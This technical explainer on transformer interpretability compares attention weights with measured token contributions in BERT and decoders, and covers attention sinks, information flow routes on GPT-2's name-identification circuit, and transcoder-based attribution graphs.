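Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model against a dataset that lists which words correspond. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, and then to the one with the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for contributions. However, a correct match does not prove that the model relied on that German word.

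### One layer with two sets of edges

Suppose one head updates BERT's classification token by attending to a separator and the words "dull" and "film". To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore normalisation and assume that the vectors the head carries from these three tokens point in the same direction. Before the update, the classification token's vector has a length of 5.6.

| Source | Attention weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Contribution | Rollout edge | Contribution edge |
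|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| "dull" | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| "film" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Old vector | – | – | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The last column shows each contribution divided by the total, 7.0. The edge from "dull" is half as strong as the separator's when measured by attention weight, but three times as strong when measured by contribution.

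A vector's length doesn't show its direction. If the separator's vector pointed opposite to the vector from "dull", it would cancel a third of what "dull" adds, but its contribution edge would still be 0.04.

### How much of its old vector a position keeps

The old vector's edge also changes, from 0.50 to 0.80. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured this share in real models. BERT normalises the vector after adding the attention update. For a given input the divisor is a known number, so they could split the normalised result exactly into terms from each source. They then calculated a mixing ratio:

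$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|s_i\|}$$

Here $c_i$ is the sum of the contributions from other positions, and $s_i$ is the contribution from position *i* itself, through the residual stream or through attention to itself. The ratio uses the length of the summed vector $c_i$, so vectors from different tokens can cancel. The ratio is 20% in the example above and would fall to 12.5% if the separator's vector were reversed.

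| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Carried vectors alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Carried vectors and the old vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row shows rollout's assumption, which on average more than doubles the share that other positions have in these models. The error compounds with depth. If all 12 of BERT's layers had the average mixing ratio, the path that stays at one position throughout would have a weight of 0.03% under rollout's assumption and 8% under the measured ratio.

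Kobayashi and colleagues give several reasons for the low mixing ratio. They estimate that the combined transformation *f* shrinks an average vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base, and high attention weights often go to vectors that are already short. The learned scale in the normalisation then reduces the attention update further relative to the old vector. The smallest models they tested don't follow this pattern. In BERT-tiny, the transformation lengthens vectors, and the mixing ratio is 37%.

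The ratio for single tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no other fixed number could replace one half. It tended to be higher in early layers. In the middle and later layers, it was 19–30% for masked tokens, compared with 15–20% overall, which makes sense because BERT can identify a masked word only from its context.

### Multiplying contributions across layers

These measurements describe single layers. To trace a prediction back to the input, GlobEnc (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) puts each layer's contributions in a matrix and multiplies the matrices, as rollout does. It includes the second normalisation in each layer, which follows the MLP, but leaves out the vector that the MLP adds, because the MLP's nonlinear function prevents an exact split by source token.

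They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), deciding how two sentences relate logically (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). As a reference, they used gradient × input, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between this reference and the result of multiplying each type of matrix across all 12 layers.

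| Edges | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
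| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Both corrections are needed. On SST-2, replacing the fixed half with the measured residual raises the correlation of attention weights from −0.24 to 0.19, and also using vector lengths raises it to 0.73. Multiplying across layers matters too, since GlobEnc's scores from the last layer alone reach only 0.41.

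Adding the first normalisation makes the description of the attention block more complete but removes the whole gain. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations in a layer have a few extreme scale factors that counteract each other, and they suspect that the second partly undoes the first. A length measured between the two normalisations is correct at that point but misleading about the whole layer.

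Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead score each carried vector by how close it lies to the sum of all the vectors, so direction counts as well as length. Their method, ALTI, measures distance by adding up absolute differences, because squaring them would give a few unusually large dimensions too much influence. It then scales the scores at each position to sum to 1 and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

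GlobEnc and ALTI still reduce each vector to one number before multiplying. Suppose a middle position holds (3, 1), where token A supplied (3, 0) and token B supplied (0, 1). Measured by vector length, A's share is 0.75. If a head in the next layer carries over only the second coordinate, everything it adds comes from B, yet the product of the edges still attributes three quarters of it to A. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a separate vector for each input token through all the layers. GlobEnc and ALTI also leave out the MLP's output, whereas Value Zeroing, a score from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), covers the whole encoder block.

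### Gradients and deletions as references

The GlobEnc correlations are only as informative as the gradients they rely on. Ferrando and colleagues instead used a deletion test like Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's, removing up to half of the text. A larger drop in probability is again better. The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2, on the longer IMDB film reviews and on subject–verb agreement. Integrated gradients, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one.

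| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Vector lengths with the first normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Rollout comes last even on agreement, where it had done well in Abnar and Zuidema's small model. ALTI comes first on all three datasets. On a fourth, Yelp reviews, the paper gives two figures for ALTI, 0.255 and 0.221, both well above GlobEnc's 0.118. Most of the gain comes from replacing length with distance to the sum. When the way of measuring size and the multiplication across layers are kept the same, that change raises the SST-2 score from 0.134 to 0.300.

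The comparison with gradients favours including the second normalisation much more strongly than the deletion test does. Including it raised the correlation with gradients on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.77. In the deletion test, it raised the score only from 0.134 to 0.174, and it lowered the score on agreement. GlobEnc's deletion scores are close to those of gradient × input, as expected if the two rank tokens similarly. ALTI did much better than gradient × input, which was possible only because it ranked tokens differently, and a comparison with gradients would have penalised that difference.

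Both references, gradients and deletion, have known faults. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a word. Deletion measures the effect of a large change, but it produces broken sentences of a kind that may not appear in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: its scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must produce inputs similar to the training data. By these conditions, gradient methods fail the first and perturbation methods fail the second.

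*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that perturbation tests on decoders can remove different amounts of information for different methods. A method that ranks the tokens well can then get a worse result because of how its scores are distributed. Another common test, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists separately from deletion, checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Rollout and ALTI cannot pass this test in general, since their scores add up to 1 whatever the model predicts.

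These objections don't affect the short separator vectors or the mixing ratio of 18.8%, which come from BERT's own arithmetic and don't depend on the reference. The choice of reference does matter for the claim that tokens with larger contributions have more influence on the prediction. The evidence that measured contributions improve on rollout is fairly strong, because GlobEnc does better than rollout under both references. The evidence that ALTI improves on GlobEnc is weaker, because that comparison relies on deletion.

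Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights, and ALTI's rankings varied less between them than gradient methods' rankings did. This stability doesn't show that ALTI is faithful to the model, since a method that ignored the model would be perfectly stable. Like rollout, ALTI cannot show which answer a token supports.

### Decoders and the first token

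Current decoders tend to attend heavily to the first token in the text, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). This token is a close parallel to BERT's separators, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), groups these first tokens with BERT's separators and defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little.

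*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the same imbalance in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The first token's value vector, the short vector inside a head, typically had between 0.05 and 0.30 of the usual length. An inequality in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, gives the consequence for a head's output $o_i$:

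$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.28. A graph of attention weights would still have an edge of 0.8 from the token with the short vector. These lengths leave out the effect of the output matrix, which Kobayashi and colleagues' measure includes, so the exact contribution could differ.

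*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained models in which each head had an extra, learnable target for attention whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this target, and the models performed about as well as models without it. This supports the idea that attention to a sink need not add anything to a head's output.

The first token's residual-stream vector, by contrast, can be very long. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium this vector's length grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. The length of a node's vector is therefore a poor guide to how much a head moves from that node.

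However, short value vectors may still have an effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the first token's value vectors in Llama-8B consistently point against those of other tokens. When the researchers set these vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, the outputs of heads that had been producing little moved towards the directions of content tokens. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. Some sinks also have large value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions. Removing the first token from every graph would therefore be as arbitrary as treating its attention weight as a measure of its contribution.

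The decoder experiments of Herasimchyk and colleagues support only part of the BERT correction. Measured residual shares greatly improved rollout, but the remainder was still divided among the tokens by attention weight, so the experiments did not test whether the lengths of the carried vectors matter. Ferrando and Voita use ALTI's edge scores in the decoders GPT-2 and Llama 2. They trace a prediction backwards and keep only the edges above a threshold, rather than multiplying the scores across layers.

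## Information flow routes for choosing a name in GPT-2

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", because John is the one giving. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, performs this task, which they call indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Ferrando and Voita tested information flow routes on the same task to compare their graphs with the heads Wang and colleagues had found by patching.

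### The circuit found by patching

A circuit is the part of a model's computation responsible for one behaviour. To find this one, Wang and colleagues wrote matching sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. They then used path patching to replace head outputs with those from the three-name sentences, starting with the routes that lead directly to the logits, and recorded how much the logit difference changed. After finding the heads that act directly on the logits, they looked for the heads that act on those, and continued backwards until they had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

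| Class of heads | Active at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Records which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
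| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, "John". These heads raise the logit of "Mary" indirectly. They add information about "John" and its position to the vector at the final "to", and the name movers compute their queries from that vector. When Wang and colleagues patched this route, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

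The model kept 87% of the logit difference when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average over three-name sentences. The circuit is still incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. They also left the MLPs intact, so the circuit describes only what the attention heads do.

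### The graph and the backward search

Ferrando and Voita's graph has two nodes for each position in each layer, one for the vector after the attention block and one for the vector after the MLP. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the graph for GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 336 nodes, plus the 14 embeddings at the bottom.

Each node is the sum of the edges that enter it. Attention edges connect the node after an attention block to the nodes just below it at the same position and all earlier positions. A residual edge adds the position's vector from before the block. The node after the MLP has only two incoming edges, one for the MLP's output and one for the vector that bypasses the MLP.

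The search starts from a single node, the vector at the final "to" after the last layer. It scores every edge that enters this node, keeps the edges above a threshold (0.04 in the graph drawn for "Mary") and moves to the nodes those edges come from. It repeats this from each of those nodes until it reaches the embeddings. The edges it keeps are the information flow routes. A head can make a large contribution at some other position and still be missing from the routes, because the search only scores edges that enter nodes it has reached.

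The routes algorithm scores each edge relative to the others that enter the same node and keeps the edge if its score passes a threshold. It does not multiply scores across layers, so a chain of five edges that each score 0.05 would survive a threshold of 0.04, although the product of their scores is about 0.0000003. A route that reaches an input word therefore shows that every step passed the threshold, but little of the word's content may have reached the top of the network.

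### Scoring an edge by its distance to the sum

Suppose that a node's vector *y* is the sum of the vectors $z_1$ to $z_m$. Ferrando and Voita define

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1\big)$$

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. As in ALTI, vectors closer to the total score higher, and a vector whose distance to *y* is greater than the length of *y* gets zero. Here are the scores for three vectors that add up to (4, 1), which has a length of 5.

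| Vector | Distance to (4, 1) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ = (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| $z_2$ = (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| $z_3$ = (0, −1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector, $z_3$, gets no edge at any threshold, but removing it would change the sum to (4, 2). A head in the next layer that reads only the second entry would then receive twice as much.

An entry of $z_j$ that has the same sign as the matching entry of *y*, and is no larger in absolute value, adds its absolute value to the proximity. An entry with the opposite sign subtracts its absolute value. So $z_1$ scores 3 + 1, and $z_2$ scores 1 + 1. The third term, $z_3$, would score −1, but the formula replaces negative results with zero, so the graph cannot show that a term opposes the sum.

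This measure works better than vector length for the pair of opposite heads described earlier, which add (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the vector (1, 0). Both heads score 0 and the old vector scores 1, so the graph has no edges for content that cancels immediately.

Cancellation can also give low scores to vectors that matter. If an entry in a vector overshoots the matching entry in the sum, the excess is subtracted from the vector's score, so a vector twice as long as *y* in the same direction scores zero. If (10, 0) and (−5, 0) add up to (5, 0), both vectors have a proximity of zero, and the importances are undefined because their denominator is zero. This exact case is unlikely in practice, since real vectors have hundreds of entries and the sums usually have many terms. But the formula gives a low score to any vector that later terms in the same sum largely cancel, whatever its effect on the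 result.

### Heads split by source and MLPs left whole

To get attention edges, Ferrando and Voita split the attention block's output into one term for each head and source position, as in the sum given at the beginning. With the attention weights and the normalisation divisor held constant, each term is a fixed linear function of the source vector. At the final "to", 12 heads and 14 source positions make 168 terms, and the old vector is the 169th. After scoring each term, they add up the scores of all heads that connect the same two positions:

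$$e_{ij} = \sum_{h} \mathrm{importance}\big(a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j L\, W^{h}_{OV},\ x^{A}_i\big)$$

Here *L* is the normalisation written as a fixed matrix, and $x^{A}_i$ is the vector at position *i* after the attention block. The edge from a position to itself also includes the score of the old vector. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita first dropped the terms below the threshold and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, but they saw little difference.

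The method treats attention weights as constant, so the name graph has no edge for the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend. The S-inhibition heads can still appear in the graph because their output is part of the vector at the final "to", and the search keeps them if that output makes up enough of the vector. The graph would look the same if the name movers never used that output. It more directly represents the earlier step, in which the S-inhibition heads carry over what the duplicate-token heads wrote at the second "John", because that content passes through the OV part.

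A later paper, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), traces credit backwards separately through a head's queries, keys and values. In traces starting from the name movers, S-inhibition heads ranked first among earlier heads on the query side and appeared there in every trace. On the key side, their median rank was 10. This agrees with the path-patching result, but a single contribution score per edge cannot distinguish the query side from the key side.

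MLPs create a different imbalance. The node after an MLP has only two incoming edges, whose scores sum to 1, so at least one must score 0.5 or more. At the final "to", the 169 attention terms have an average score of 0.006. Ferrando and Voita expected MLPs to outscore heads because their method divides the attention block into small parts but leaves the MLP whole. They suggest separate thresholds as an option but did not try them. A thick MLP edge next to thin attention edges therefore partly reflects how finely the graph divides each block.

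### Known heads and generic heads

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for the name sentences and counted how often each head had at least one edge in the graph. The heads that appeared often were largely the ones in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which is good evidence that contributions alone can locate most of it. Several other heads appeared in almost every graph, although patching had not found them.

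To test whether these extra heads were related to the task, Ferrando and Voita repeated the count on the three-name sentences and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other, which removed the extra heads. These heads contribute to the final vector whether or not the sentence repeats a name, so they seem to do something generic. OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads, had similar routes.

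The subtraction also affected the previous-token heads, which Wang and colleagues include in the circuit. These heads were important in both kinds of sentence, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that they aren't specific to the task, and count this as an advantage of their method over patching. But the subtraction compares how often a head appears, while path patching replaces what the head writes. A previous-token head is active in both sentences, but it records "John" in one and an unrelated name in the other, and the induction heads need the record of "John" to find the repeat. A head can therefore do the same general job in both sentences and still be necessary for this answer.

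The result of a subtraction also depends on the contrasting prompt. In a second task, about ranges of years, Ferrando and Voita found that a small change to that prompt changed which heads looked specific to the task.

### Five seconds against eight minutes

The routes algorithm runs the model once, then only adds and compares stored vectors. Ferrando and Voita report that it takes 5 seconds for 50 name sentences, compared with 8 minutes on a single GPU for ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that automates the patching experiments. That makes the routes algorithm 96 times faster, which they round to a hundred. They took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper, so differences in hardware may account for some of the speedup.

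ACDC is also a slow baseline. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that it often takes hours to find a circuit and recovers the known circuits no better than faster methods do. One of those faster methods, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each patch instead of running it, so a method can be much faster than ACDC and still target causal effects. Speed also doesn't determine which heads belong in the circuit, and ACDC itself tends to miss the negative name movers.

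### The first full stop in Llama 2

Because the search needs no contrasting prompt, Ferrando and Voita could also apply their edge scores to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and recorded the importance of every head and MLP for each token. They plotted the tokens in two dimensions, with similar records close together. Function words such as prepositions formed clusters by part of speech, while nouns and other content words mixed in one large cluster. The records depended more on the current token than on the next one.

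In one outlying cluster, 823 of the 826 points represented the first full stop in a text. For these tokens, the heads and MLPs had almost no importance except in the first few and last few layers. In the drawn graph, the route is a nearly unbroken line of residual edges from bottom to top. The pattern is the same even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as with the one after "St" in "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas".

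Ferrando and Voita explain this by comparing the full stop with the special token at the start of every text. In one head in layer 18, positions after the full stop divide their attention between it and the start token. They say the full stop acts like the start token for later tokens until the last three layers. The full stop appears to have become an attention sink, like the separators in BERT.

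The blocks may still write to the full stop's vector despite this pattern. Importance is a share of a sum, so if that vector grows as the first token's does in GPT-2 Medium, block outputs of normal length will receive only a small share. The high importance of the first few layers fits this explanation. So does concurrent work by Cancedda (2024), cited by Ferrando and Voita, which suggests that an early MLP causes the behaviour by writing into a particular part of the vector space.

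Heads that mainly carry over the preceding token were nearly always the most important in their layers. Other heads mattered only for one kind of text. Some of the most important heads for addition problems were among the least important for web pages.

### The case for and against attribution

Ferrando and Voita give three reasons for measuring contributions instead of patching. Patching requires someone to design contrasting prompts, so it works only for behaviours that fit a template, and the results vary with the template. It also needs a separate run of the model for every component or edge, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Finally, a model can compensate for a missing component, which makes the measured effect too small.

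When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. An analyst who removed the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter, although they make most of the direct contribution to the logit for "Mary" in the intact model. Attribution avoids this mistake because it doesn't change the run it describes.

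The same result supports the opposite argument. The model hardly needs the name movers to answer correctly, so a component's large contribution does not show that the answer depends on it. Ablation reveals this redundancy, which a graph of the undisturbed run does not show. A route traces information flow as arithmetical contributions, but someone who wants to change the model's answer or predict the result of an edit needs to know what the answer causally depends on.

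Chen and colleagues found a more general problem with contributions when they applied their own backward method to the name task. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. They counted how often each component appeared in the traces for the name sentences and for three-name controls. On the controls, the frequency dropped by 30 to 70 percentage points for components of the patching circuit in layers 2 to 6 but barely changed for those in the first layer, which suggests that the first-layer components work like a constant offset.

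Ferrando and Voita also needed a contrast, the three-name sentences, to separate the generic heads from the rest. Their method can trace any prediction without a template, but it needs one to identify which parts of a route are specific to a task.

### Uses of the method since 2025

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used information flow routes because patching would have taken too much compute. They traced how OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, completes 160 factual sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of", using 40 snapshots from training and the final model. The number of heads in the routes grew from 113 to 423. Heads that took part in only one answer changed the most. Even between the last snapshot and the final model, the overlap in this group was 0.2, where 1 means identical sets.

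The MLPs seemed much more stable, and most of them contributed to all kinds of tokens. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may result from how they measured it. They required an MLP to appear far more often than a head before giving it a role, and each MLP contains thousands of units that could be changing individually. They also did not check the routes against patching. They could not apply the method to the Pythia models, because those models compute attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, leaving no vector between the two blocks to serve as a node.

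Two tests by Chen and colleagues show what information flow routes can and cannot explain about a name. The first found that the route scores rank input tokens well. They ranked the tokens of 300 ordinary sentences by several methods and erased them one by one, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. The gap between the two probability curves was 0.084 for information flow routes, almost the same as the 0.085 for Chen and colleagues' own method, and close to zero for a random order.

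The second test measured how much credit a name in a three-name sentence gets for the prediction of that same name and for the prediction of another. The paper's own method gave it 23.9% and 8.7%, while information flow routes gave it 7.2% both times. The information flow results had to be the same because the search starts from the final vector, before the model has turned it into a score for any particular word, so the graph for "Mary" is also the graph for "John".

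Information flow routes gave the second "John" 4.8% of the credit and the first 11.2%. Chen and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model suppresses the repeated name. But the percentages would be identical if one asked about "Mary", so they alone cannot show which name the second "John" makes less likely.

The name task remains the most replicated task in circuit research, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits. The six algorithms it validates on the task do not include information flow routes. In recent work the method appears more often as a way to score input tokens. This scoring is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as current models often do, than when it gives a one-word answer like GPT-2's. Each word the model writes becomes a new input token with its own embedding, so a backward search from the answer can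 end at that word without reaching whatever made the model choose it.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that answer questions about images. In one example, attribution directly from the answer ranked the image patch with an officer's cap 164th out of 176. Adding up all paths through the generated words moved it to 2nd. When a model correctly counted two dogs, the ten highest-scored tokens under information flow routes included none from the image. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, Yuan and colleagues also deleted tokens in order of their scores, a test where a lower result is better. Information flow routes scored 0.222, compared with 0.273 for attention rollout and 0.180 for their own method. Their method also rescales image scores to match the measured effect of masking the whole image, so summing over paths accounts for only part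 of its gain.

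## An attribution graph for an invented acronym

Information flow routes give each MLP a single edge and produce the same graph for every word that the model might predict. Attribution graphs instead replace each MLP with many small units that have their own edges, and they trace back from the logit of one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them in March 2025, using the name of a fictional organisation as an example. They gave an 18-layer research model from Anthropic the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG".

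"DAG" is one token in this model's vocabulary. The tokenizer writes capitals as lower-case text after a special caps-lock token, so the prompt ends in "n" and the model has to predict "dag", which it does with a probability of 99.2%. The graph should show how the model gets from three words earlier in the prompt to a token that combines their initials.

### Transcoders

Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. These features are often easy to interpret, but they are awkward for tracing a computation, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A feature before an MLP can affect a feature after it only through the MLP's nonlinear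 neurons, so the strength of the link changes from one input to the next. If patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, we still don't know whether it always does so, or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders instead, an idea that two earlier groups had proposed but not explored. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it does so through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each of these units is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. The decoder vector, multiplied by the activation, is what the feature adds to the output. If feature *s* is in an earlier layer than feature *t* and both are at the same token position, the direct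 contribution of *s* to *t* through the residual stream is

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of *s*, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of *t*. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every text, and only the activation varies.

This separation also lets researchers study a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small with every token embedding. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but they are better for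 drawing graphs because the link between one feature and the next is simple.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder stands in for one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream in one layer but helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream that layer *ℓ* reads and $z^{\ell}$ for the list of feature activations in that layer, the two steps are

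$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(x^{\ell}\,W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} z^{k}\,W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

JumpReLU takes a feature's pre-activation and returns it unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns zero. The second equation adds up what all features in layer *ℓ* and earlier layers write to layer *ℓ*. The sum $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so a feature in the lowest layer of the transcoder has 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the top layer has one.

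Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|d^{\ell}_i\|\,z^{\ell}_i\big)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. The vector $d^{\ell}_i$ is all the decoder vectors of feature *i* joined end to end, and *λ* and *c* are constants that the researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of $d^{\ell}_i$ so that training can't lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features, whereas the one Dunefsky and colleagues used grows in proportion to the activation.

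The largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%, and an average of 88 features are active per token. At that rate, the eight tokens of the acronym prompt would have about 700 active features in total.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs and call the result the replacement model. Attention still runs as usual, but each layer now receives slightly wrong inputs, and the errors can build up. To leave out trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. This figure is an average over those prompts, so it doesn't show how well the replacement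 model handles the acronym, where the original is almost certain.

To study one prompt, they build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. It uses fixed attention patterns and normalisation divisors taken from the original model's run on the prompt. It also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every token position and layer. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node.

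The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's logits and intermediate vectors on this prompt. The match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always returned zero would also produce a match, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP outputs, but a graph built from it would have no features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Even a transcoder with small errors may compute its outputs through different steps than the MLPs it replaces.

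### The weight of an edge

The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues normally include just enough of the most likely output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. For the acronym, "dag" alone covers that much.

An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

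$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} d_{s,\ell}\;\pi_p\;e_t^{\top}$$

The first sum runs over the layers that *s* writes to before *t* reads from the residual stream, and $d_{s,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of *s* for layer *ℓ*. The second sum runs over every route *p* from layer *ℓ* to *t*. In each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and OV matrix. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of these steps, including the fixed normalisation.

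No route passes through an MLP, because features and error nodes replace the MLPs. If *s* affects *t* by activating a third feature, this influence appears as two edges, one into the third feature and one out of it. An edge can therefore span many layers and several heads, but it passes through no intermediate feature.

Take a case in which *s* and *t* are at the same position and *s* has an activation of 2. The residual route has a weight of 0.3. A head that gives half its attention to its own position provides a second route, and its OV matrix turns the decoder vector into one whose dot product with $e_t$ is −0.6. The edge is

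$$2 \times \big(0.3 + 0.5 \times (-0.6)\big) = 2 \times (0.3 - 0.3) = 0$$

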